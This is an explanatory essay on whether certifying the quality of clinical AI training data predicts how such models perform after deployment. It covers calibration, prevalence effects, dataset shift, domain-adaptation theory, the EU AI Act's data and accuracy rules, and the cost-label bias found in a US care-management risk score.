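# Does Certifying Training Data Quality Predict How a Clinical AI Model Behaves After Deployment?

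## What a data certificate describes and what a behavioural guarantee would need

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Some models are short regression formulas that a doctor could calculate by hand, and others are neural networks that read raw images. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 and more than 300 for cardiovascular disease, and add that very few models reach routine practice. Many commercial models count as medical devices. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) report in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 devices containing AI by March 2025.

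Clinical AI models learn their behaviour from data, so it makes sense for regulators to inspect that data, and European Union law provides for this for high-risk AI systems. A data certification is a finding by a regulator, an assessor or a standards body that a dataset and its management meet stated quality criteria. Doctors who will act on the model's output want to know how often it will be wrong about their own patients, both now and in a few years. For that they would need a behavioural guarantee, which is a claim that the model's error rates or calibration will stay within stated limits under stated conditions of use. Whether data certification is good evidence for a behavioural guarantee is mostly an empirical question, but part of it is a matter of logic and requires some further definitions.

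### Training, testing and the alert threshold

Developers begin with records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Each record's outcome is its label. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's parameters until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A flexible model will also fit chance patterns in the sample, so its score on its training data overstates how well it predicts outcomes for new patients.

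Collins and colleagues show how much testing a model on the patients it learned from can inflate its score. They drew samples of different sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted models to predict death within 28 days, giving each model four real predictors and ten columns of noise. A model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Models fitted to small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1 on the patients they had learned from.

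Internal validation corrects for this. The developers set some patients aside, or repeatedly resample the same patients, and measure the model on cases that did not shape it. But this cannot reveal the effects of anything common to the whole source, because the test patients attended the same hospital, were scanned on the same machines, and had their diagnoses coded by the same clerks. Testing how the model performs elsewhere requires external validation, which uses data from a different institution or setting. In local validation, a hospital tests the model on its own patients, before use and at intervals afterwards.

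Before a predicted probability can guide a decision, somebody must choose a threshold above which the software raises an alert or the doctor acts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and experts often recommend a threshold of 10%. A threshold of t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms for each true one, so at 10% the surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range between 5% (nineteen false alarms per true one) and 40% (three for every two). Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about harms, and it assumes that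 the model's probabilities are accurate.

### What the performance figures measure

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold the model flagged 578 women; 414 of them had cancer and 164 did not. Among the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A doctor looking at an alert needs the PPV, because nobody yet knows whether the patient has the condition.

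These three figures depend on the threshold, unlike the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For ADNEX, the AUROC was 0.91. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though women at extreme risk would then fall below the surgical threshold.

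Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which measures of ranking do not assess. Statisticians usually summarise it with two numbers, both from a logistic regression of the true outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk. The calibration slope is the coefficient on the log-odds and is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The calibration intercept, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, is ideally 0. An intercept above 0 means that the model underestimates risk on average.

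ADNEX had an acceptable calibration slope of 0.93, but its intercept of 0.81 showed that it underestimated risk. There were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had, on average, a real risk nearer 20%. A surgeon who used a 10% threshold in that population was in effect using a 20% threshold, and accepting four unnecessary operations per cancer instead of nine. The AUROC of 0.91 does not measure this error.

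PPV has a peculiarity of its own, which matters a good deal for regulation. It depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and run it on 1,000 patients in three places.

| Patients with the condition | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
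|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The model and its training data are the same in every row, yet about half the alarms are false at 10% prevalence and six out of seven are false at 2%. The top row uses 50% because Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) note in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, that studies for regulatory approval commonly use a prevalence of around 50%, mainly to keep the sample size manageable. A manufacturer can therefore report an 89% PPV to a regulator in good faith, even though the PPV will be 14% in hospitals where prevalence is 2%.

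The table holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but in practice they vary too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about one in three of which found a significant association between test accuracy and prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of added prevalence. This weakens the example slightly, because specificity would then be higher in a ward with few cases. At the top of that range, a drop in prevalence from 10% to 2% would raise specificity from 90% to about 94%, giving a PPV of about 21% instead of 14%, so most alarms would still be false. Other differences between patients can matter more. The same article reports that a positive exercise test for coronary disease multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure but by only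 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure.

### How the data in use come to differ

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Guan and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y has changed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires primary care practices in a rural area and then has a different population on its wards. The inputs can also change when the same patients are measured differently. The letter's supplement describes a commercial melanoma detector whose specificity differed by up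 to 40% on the same lesions, depending on whether someone had marked the skin with a surgical pen.

Label shift is a change in how common a condition is, without a change in how patients with or without it look. A chest X-ray system at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam comes close to an example. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that 48.4% of the training images were abnormal, compared with 27.9% of those at the hospital. The system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, dropped from 0.831 to 0.653. If sensitivity and PPV were both 0.83 in the development data, the lower prevalence alone would bring the F1 score to about 0.74, so something else probably contributed too. One possible cause is that the training data mixed two types of radiography, while the hospital used only one. Another is that many of the missed cases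 had rib or collarbone fractures, which made up 0.46% of the training examples.

Concept shift occurs when the same inputs come to imply a different chance of the outcome. For example, older blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, came back positive almost only in heart attacks, whereas newer high-sensitivity tests come back positive in a variety of situations. If a hospital switches to a newer test, a model trained on results from the old one will still see "troponin detected" in the record, but that result is now weaker evidence of a heart attack. The Covid-19 pandemic similarly altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off a sepsis alert in April 2020.

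Finlayson and colleagues instead group shifts by cause: changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. This list is more usable for a hospital because people know about a new scanner or billing rule on the day it arrives, while the statistical type of the resulting shift may take months of outcomes to establish. The shift may also never fit neatly into one type. When the US Medicare and Medicaid agency changed its sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight and recorded mortality among those patients fell, because the change affected which patients got the label. The move from the ICD-9 to the ICD-10 international disease classification also abruptly shifted the recorded prevalence of one diagnostic category in six by more than 20%. A dataset from before such a change can be complete, accurate and well governed,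 and a certificate attesting to this would remain true afterwards.

The consensus paper *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), from a working group at the UK medicines regulator, warns that a fall in performance does not identify concept shift, since changes in the inputs or in prevalence can produce the same pattern.

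Some shifts are milder than others. In a study of patients hospitalised with heart failure, *Validation of prediction models* found that predictor effects barely varied between centres or periods, while the baseline risk of the outcome varied substantially. Under such a shift, a model still ranks patients well but overestimates or underestimates their risk overall. For example, a sepsis model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate underpredicts risk at one with a 20% rate. Adjusting the model's intercept is an easy fix, but it requires data on local outcomes.

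### A limit on error in a new place

All of this might suggest that nothing general connects performance in one place to performance in another. There is in fact a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new population (the target, T) in terms of the population it learned from (the source, S). Leaving out a margin for finite samples, it reads:

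error(T) ≤ error(S) + ½ × distance(S, T) + λ

The source error is how often the model is wrong about patients like those in its training data. A good internal validation estimates it.

The distance between the two populations depends on how often models in the class the developers are choosing from disagree with each other. Any two of these models have a disagreement rate in each population, which is the share of patients for whom their predictions differ. The distance is twice the largest difference between the two populations' rates for any pair of models. Population differences that do not change any pair's disagreement rate do not affect the distance.

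The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single model can achieve. If the two hospitals use different troponin tests and the record does not show which one was used, no single model can be right in both, and λ is large however much data the developers collect.

The proof compares the trained model with that best joint model. In the target, the trained model's error is at most the joint model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. This disagreement rate differs between source and target by at most half the distance. In the source, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two models' errors. Combining these three bounds gives the formula, where λ is the sum of the joint model's source and target errors.

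A data certificate describes the source. If it is accurate, the test set is a fair, correctly labelled sample and the measured source error is credible. That error may still be large, because people can train a bad model on excellent data. Distance depends on both the source population and the population where the model is used. Similarly, data can be representative only of a particular population. A certificate can therefore help establish the distance only if someone has also described the place of use.

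Suppose a model has a source error of 5%, half the distance is 10 points, and λ is 6%. The limit on its error in the new hospital is then 21%. If the developers clean their data and reduce the source error to 3%, the limit falls to 19%.

The description of the place of use need not include outcomes, at least for estimating the distance. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled records, by pooling records from both places and training a classifier to guess where each came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the populations are close. If it tells them apart perfectly, half the distance is 1 and the limit allows an error of 100%. Real hospitals may well be this easy to tell apart, by scanner or by coding habits, even where a model would work well in both. The theorem is therefore a poor way to predict an error rate, because the real error may be far below the limit.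 It also covers only misclassification, not calibration. It is useful here because it identifies the information that a guarantee has to draw on.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, even a cleverer training method needs all of that information if it has no labelled cases from the target. One of their examples can be adapted to a blood test. At one hospital, all the patients are healthy and have results at odd-numbered steps on a fine scale. At the other, all the patients are ill and have results at even-numbered steps. The two sets of results interleave so finely that the distance is close to zero. No result means "healthy" in one place and "ill" in the other, so there is no concept shift. Each hospital has a perfect rule of its own, but the best rule from the first hospital is wrong about nearly everyone at the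 second, because λ is close to 1, which cannot be detected from the unlabelled data.

The example shows that similar-looking patients and a stable relation between inputs and outcomes are not enough to guarantee how a model will behave in a new setting. No disease behaves like the one in the example, and the example is no reason to expect models to fail in new settings.

A more hopeful line of work tries to estimate a model's error at a new site before anyone uses it there. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) does this while also addressing a second problem, that doctors learn the true outcome only for patients they decide to test. Its method reweights the source hospital's patients to resemble those at the new hospital and corrects for who was tested. In experiments on an intensive-care database, it tracked the true error better than methods that correct only one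 of the two problems. The method needs unlabelled records from the new hospital and two assumptions that the data cannot directly test: that inputs and outcomes are related in the same way at both hospitals, and that the decision to test depended only on what is in the record. The first assumption rules out concept shift, so anyone unwilling to make it must collect outcomes at the new hospital.

### Three claims inside one question

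"Does certified data predict good behaviour?" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that good data predict good test results on held-out patients from the same source. This claim concerns only the source error, and it should hold because wrong labels and small samples make both the model and the test less reliable.

A stronger claim is that good data predict good results at a new site. That depends on the distance and λ, and the evidence is mixed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for death from covid-19 that other researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction intervals for a new cohort were 0.63 to 0.87 for AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths. Across 104 cardiovascular models,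 the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data, and about a third of that fall came from the new patients being more alike and so harder to rank. Another covid-19 model, ISARIC 4C, which Collins and colleagues use as an example, performed more consistently. Its developers had 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK, left out one region at a time for testing, and got an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.77 in every one. The breadth of the data may have helped, but the regions may also have been similar because they shared a country, an epidemic and a health service.

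The strongest claim is that good data predict good results later, at the same hospital or anywhere else. No dataset contains the years after its collection, so a certificate can support this claim only with an assumption about how fast medicine changes. Van Calster and colleagues say that even good results at dozens of recent sites would not guarantee that a model will work at the next site or in the future. Collins and colleagues see the same evidence more favourably, saying that each good external result makes success in an untried setting more likely. The two positions are compatible, because results can be evidence of future success without guaranteeing it. How far that evidence falls short of a guarantee in practice depends on how particular models have fared. A model can do well on one of the claims and badly on the next, as when a sepsis alert works in January but has to be switched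 off in April.

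## The European Union's data-quality requirement for high-risk AI

The clearest legal example of data certification is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets quality criteria for the data behind "high-risk" AI systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 10 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. No manufacturer has yet had to satisfy Article 10 to sell a device, so nobody can compare devices that passed with devices that failed.

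A medical AI system is high-risk under Article 6 if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess that device before sale. The device laws are the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and its counterpart for laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). Annex III separately lists some clinical software as high-risk, such as systems for triaging emergency patients.

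### What a manufacturer must show about its data

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, sets out the current Article 10, which covers training, validation and testing data. The Act uses these terms somewhat differently from clinical researchers. Developers use "validation data" to tune the training process, and these data can be part of the training set, so the term does not refer to external validation. "Testing data" provide an independent evaluation before sale, but the definition does not require them to come from another hospital.

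Paragraph 2 lists eight matters that the manufacturer's data practices must cover. Suppose a company trains a sepsis alert on records from four German hospitals and wants to sell it across the EU.

| Article 10(2) | Subject | What the company might document |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | The alert predicts sepsis six hours ahead from vital signs and blood tests |
| (b) | Collection, origin and original purpose | The hospitals kept the records for treatment and billing |
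| (c) | Labelling, cleaning, updating and merging | Diagnosis codes serve as labels |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure | A sepsis code means that the patient had sepsis |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | The number of sepsis cases, and whether it is large enough |
| (f) | Possible biases | Staff may miss sepsis more often in some groups of patients |
| (g) | Measures against those biases | Doctors review a sample of records from those groups |
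| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance | The data include no children, so the company collects more or limits the alert to adults |

Most of these entries describe how the company worked. Point (d) may be the most useful for predicting the model's behaviour, because it requires the company to write down how it assumes its labels relate to the disease. That assumption can still become false if a health agency rewrites its sepsis codes, as the US Medicare and Medicaid agency did, but someone who has read the entry can then expect trouble.

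Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom hospitals will use the system. A manufacturer can meet these criteria with one dataset or several combined.

The data-quality requirements all depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore chooses the population that its data must represent. If it chooses "adult inpatients in the EU", the data can represent that population well but a particular hospital badly. For example, the sepsis rate could be 10% across all the hospitals but 2% in one and 20% in another.

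Article 10(4) requires the data to take into account the features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. This is the only part of Article 10 that bears directly on the distance between source and target in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, while the rest mainly concerns the source error.

Paragraph 5 used to let manufacturers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment replaced it with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, which has applied since July 2026. Hospitals that use a high-risk system may now do the same where strictly necessary, although the Act does not require them to. Whoever processes the data must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects patients, but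 a hospital may have to collect the data again to check whether the bias has returned.

Under paragraph 6, a system that involves no training, such as a set of hand-written rules, must meet the criteria only for its testing data.

No paragraph sets a maximum age for the data. The list of preparation steps includes "updating", and an assessor could reasonably say that records from before a change in troponin testing are no longer "relevant", but the text leaves that judgment to the assessor.

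### The presumption for data from the intended setting

Under Article 42, a system is presumed to comply with paragraph 4 if it was trained and tested on data reflecting the specific setting in which it is intended to be used. A model trained and tested on data from French district hospitals, and sold for use in such hospitals, would qualify for this presumption.

Some evidence supports this. The ISARIC 4C covid-19 model performed consistently across the UK regions that its data came from. But its developers had measured its performance in each region, whereas the presumption depends on where the data came from, regardless of test results.

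The presumption is also narrow. It does not extend to paragraph 3, so data from the right hospitals could still fail because the labels are wrong, or to the Act's separate requirements on accuracy. Article 42 also does not specify how closely data must match a setting to "reflect" it. A presumption for "district hospitals" would cover two such hospitals in the same country, even though they can use different scanners and have different coding habits.

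### Who checks a medical device, and on what documents

Notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to assess products before sale, will check most AI medical devices. Article 43 of the AI Act adds the Act's requirements to the assessment these bodies already carry out under device law. Manufacturers can submit a single set of technical documentation for both laws.

Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of that documentation. They include the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training sets, how the developer obtained and selected them, and the procedures for labelling and cleaning them. They also include the metrics, the characteristics of the test data, and signed and dated test reports.

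Besides reviewing the documentation, the notified body gets full access under Annex VII to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires this. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters. A thorough assessor could therefore learn a good deal about the data and about how the model behaves, at least on the data the manufacturer has.

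Annex VII of the Act gives considerable weight to training data in their own right. If a system fails the training-data requirement, the manufacturer must retrain it before applying again. Read literally, the rule applies even to a model that has performed well at ten outside hospitals. A regulator who cared only about performance would have no reason for such a rule, but one who also wanted to prevent discrimination or to trace the cause of a failure might.

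Notified bodies designated under device law may assess AI systems if their national authority has already checked their independence and competence, including whether they have staff who understand AI and data. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Most Annex III systems, including emergency triage software that is not a medical device, get a weaker check, in which the provider assesses its own compliance without a notified body. If the medical device laws cover the triage software, the device procedure applies instead.

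A certificate for a product such as a medical device can last up to five years before reassessment. The notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if it finds that the system no longer complies and the manufacturer does not correct the problem. A "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change to the AI system, also requires a new assessment. A hospital that buys a new scanner or takes in patients from a different region has not changed the AI system, so dataset shift alone does not trigger a reassessment.

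### Accuracy and robustness under Article 15

Article 15 directly regulates how a high-risk system behaves, requiring an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and consistent performance in both throughout its lifecycle. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment. If it continues to learn after sale, the developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its inputs. The article also covers cybersecurity, including attacks that tamper with the training data.

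The manufacturer must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Together, these provisions come close in form to a behavioural guarantee, since they require a stated level of performance and stated conditions.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not name the metrics a manufacturer must declare, although the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A manufacturer could declare only an AUROC, which would not reveal an underestimate of risk like ADNEX's. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results, but the chosen metrics can still leave out calibration.

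The other difficulty is that a notified body assessing a device in 2028 cannot observe how it performs in 2032, so before sale it can judge consistency over the lifecycle only from the design and from plans. Evidence about the later years has to come from monitoring the device in use, which Article 72 requires.

### The case for Article 10

Article 10 is one of a group of requirements that also includes risk management throughout the system's life, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight and the requirements of Article 15. Legislators did not intend Article 10 to guarantee a system's behaviour by itself, so it is fairer to judge it by what it adds to the others.

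One argument for the requirement is that it makes accuracy figures believable, because Article 10 applies to testing data as well as training data. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will appear to be 95% accurate. Worse, a model that has learned the same labelling mistakes from its training data will get credit for repeating them. Nobody can tell from the score alone which has happened.

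A hospital can also compare its own patients with the people in the training data. In the Vietnamese chest X-ray deployment, the lower prevalence of abnormal images at the hospital could by itself explain about half of the fall in the system's F1 score. A hospital that knew the prevalence in the training data could have predicted that part of the fall before running the software. If it had also known how rare rib and collarbone fractures were among the training examples, it could have guessed that some of the missed cases would be these fractures.

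This benefit depends on the information reaching the hospital, which the Act does not guarantee. The full technical documentation goes to notified bodies and public authorities. The instructions for use have to describe the datasets or the performance in particular groups of patients only "when appropriate". A hospital that wants to know the prevalence in the training data may have to make disclosure a condition of purchase.

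### How an assessor would measure data quality

"Sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether a dataset qualifies. EU product law usually handles this kind of ambiguity through harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a manufacturer that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

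The relevant standard for Article 10, prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets in AI, is still a draft, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Article. The European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the standards remain late, the Commission can adopt common specifications. Because prEN 18284 is a draft and Article 10's requirement does not yet apply, there is no record that could link conformity with the standard to the later performance of models. Conformity with a final version would still establish only that the data meet Article 10.

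The international ISO/IEC 5259 series is further along. It covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in general, not only in medicine. One part defines measures for characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness, and others cover management and governance. Organisations choose the measures and targets that suit their purpose.

Such measures are useful for finding defects, but datasets with the same score can differ in ways that affect a model. Suppose two datasets each have 98% of their results for lactate, a blood test that helps doctors recognise sepsis. The missing 2% are scattered at random in the first dataset, while in the second they belong to patients who died before a nurse could draw blood. Both datasets get the same completeness score, even though the second lacks results from some of its most informative cases. The series defines how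 to measure a dataset but provides no evidence that a higher score leads to better performance in a new hospital.

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law on access to health records, creates a data quality and utility label. Dataset holders fill in the label, which is compulsory for datasets that received public funding. It describes a dataset's documentation, technical quality (such as completeness, accuracy and timeliness), maturity of quality management, and coverage, including the period and population. The coverage entries could help a developer estimate how closely a dataset matches the intended patients. Most of the rules on reusing health data apply only from March 2029, so there is no body of labelled datasets yet for testing whether the label predicts anything.

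In 2024, Schwabe and other medical researchers proposed the METRIC framework, based on a systematic review of the data-quality literature. It has 15 dimensions in five groups: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. Timeliness is a welcome inclusion because Article 10 sets no limit on the age of data. The researchers gathered dimensions that others had considered important, but did not train models on higher- and lower-scoring datasets and compare the results.

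STANDING Together is an international consensus from the same year, with more than 350 contributors from 58 countries. It makes 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting health datasets and 11 on using them. They include reporting which groups are missing from a dataset and checking how a model performs in the groups most at risk of harm. It doesn't score datasets, so there is no rating to correlate with model performance. Its authority rests on expert agreement. The advice to check performance is probably its most predictive part, but it concerns the model's behaviour more than the data.

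So none of the five comes with evidence that its ratings predict how a model will perform later. Such evidence might still appear. But a score for the training data alone, even if it predicts a model's average performance across hospitals, cannot explain why the same model does well in one hospital and badly in another. The covid-19 model that researchers tested on 24 cohorts had one training dataset, which would have had one quality score, yet its performance varied widely between cohorts.

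### How much of this will reach medical devices

Eglovitch (2026) explains in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that, under the current law, AI Act duties apply in addition to the device regulations. The July 2026 amendment lets the Commission reduce this overlap by limiting specific requirements, including Articles 10 and 15, where a product law already gives equal or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027, and must publish guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures by 1 August 2027. Until the delegated acts exist, device manufacturers cannot be sure how much of Article 10 will apply to them.

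Many devices will also be exempt because the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before 2 August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date is when the first unit of a model went on sale, so a manufacturer could start selling a system in July 2028 and supply new hospitals with the same design for years without ever showing that its data meet Article 10. A model that is never updated is exposed to drift, but if retraining counts as a significant change, manufacturers have a reason to avoid it, because retraining would subject them to the full set of requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear whether this includes public hospitals.

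On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of the device regulations that Amand-Eeckhout (2026) describes as a response to unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the proposal would move device law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, so Article 10 would no longer bind device manufacturers. The proposal would allow the Commission to write AI requirements into device law instead, but would not oblige it to. By contrast, when the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B in July 2026, they obliged the Commission to carry over the AI Act's requirements.

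The same law kept medical devices in Section A. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the Parliament had wanted to integrate the AI rules into the product laws, but the Council wanted parallel rules and prevailed. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, objects to reopening the question so soon and notes that a draft opinion from the Parliament's internal market committee rejects the move. Consumer advocates call the move "an unacceptable rollback" in a joint letter, BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (2026). According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the Parliament's health committee has approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's original proposal.

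The dispute is partly about whether evidence of a model's behaviour makes separate evidence about its data unnecessary. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of pathology software for detecting cancer. The software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and follow the product after sale under the MDR, so the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check. This is a fair point about average performance, since a good clinical study is better evidence of that than any description of the training data, but it is weaker for small groups. A study of 1,000 patients might include 20 with cancer from a particular minority, and a model that detects 18 of those 20 cancers could easily have a true sensitivity of 75% in that group. Knowing that the training data contained almost nobody from that group would be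 a reason to test more of them.

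## Failures that could be seen in the training data: a cost-based risk score and chest X-ray models

Inspecting training data is useful only if inspectors can find faults that later affect patients. The best evidence that they can comes from a risk score that American health systems used to allocate extra care, and from neural networks that read chest X-rays. In both cases the fault was in the data before anyone ran the model on a new patient. An ordinary inspection might still have missed it, since much of the data would have passed a check for completeness, accuracy and representativeness.

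### A risk score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These services are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access, rare for outside researchers, to its inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and data on the patients' later health.

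The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so in effect they had to be sicker to get the same place.

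The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race as an input. Spending was a measurable proxy for the need for care, and it seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more to treat.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, competing demands from work or childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. If a White patient's care will cost $10,000 and an equally ill Black patient's care will cost $8,199, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the Black patient lower. Improving the model's accuracy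 would not remove this gap, because the costs themselves differ.

The product predicted costs well, as it was designed to do. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predictions with the cost label separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong.

### What happened when the label changed

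Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. All three used the same patients and training procedure, and again excluded race. "Avoidable costs" are costs from emergency visits and hospital stays. The figures describe the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
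|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Since only the label changed, it must explain the near-doubling in the share of Black patients. The health label is less useful to a health system that mainly wants to save money, because the patients it selects account for less of the system's spending. Choosing a label is therefore partly a decision about what the programme is for, and that decision cannot be made by measuring data quality.

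The study's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients among those above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The rise measures the size of the disparity, but no model they trained achieved it.

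The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then switched to a label that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong confirmation because it came from a much larger dataset and from a company with an interest in a different result.

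Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

### The question that would have exposed the cost label

The cost label would have passed checks for completeness and accuracy, because insurers record what they pay and the dollar amounts were right. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have removed the bias, since their records would have shown the same lower spending.

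*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed even a conventional test of validity as a well-measured label. The history supports this. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so experts had already reviewed the product and shared its assumption.

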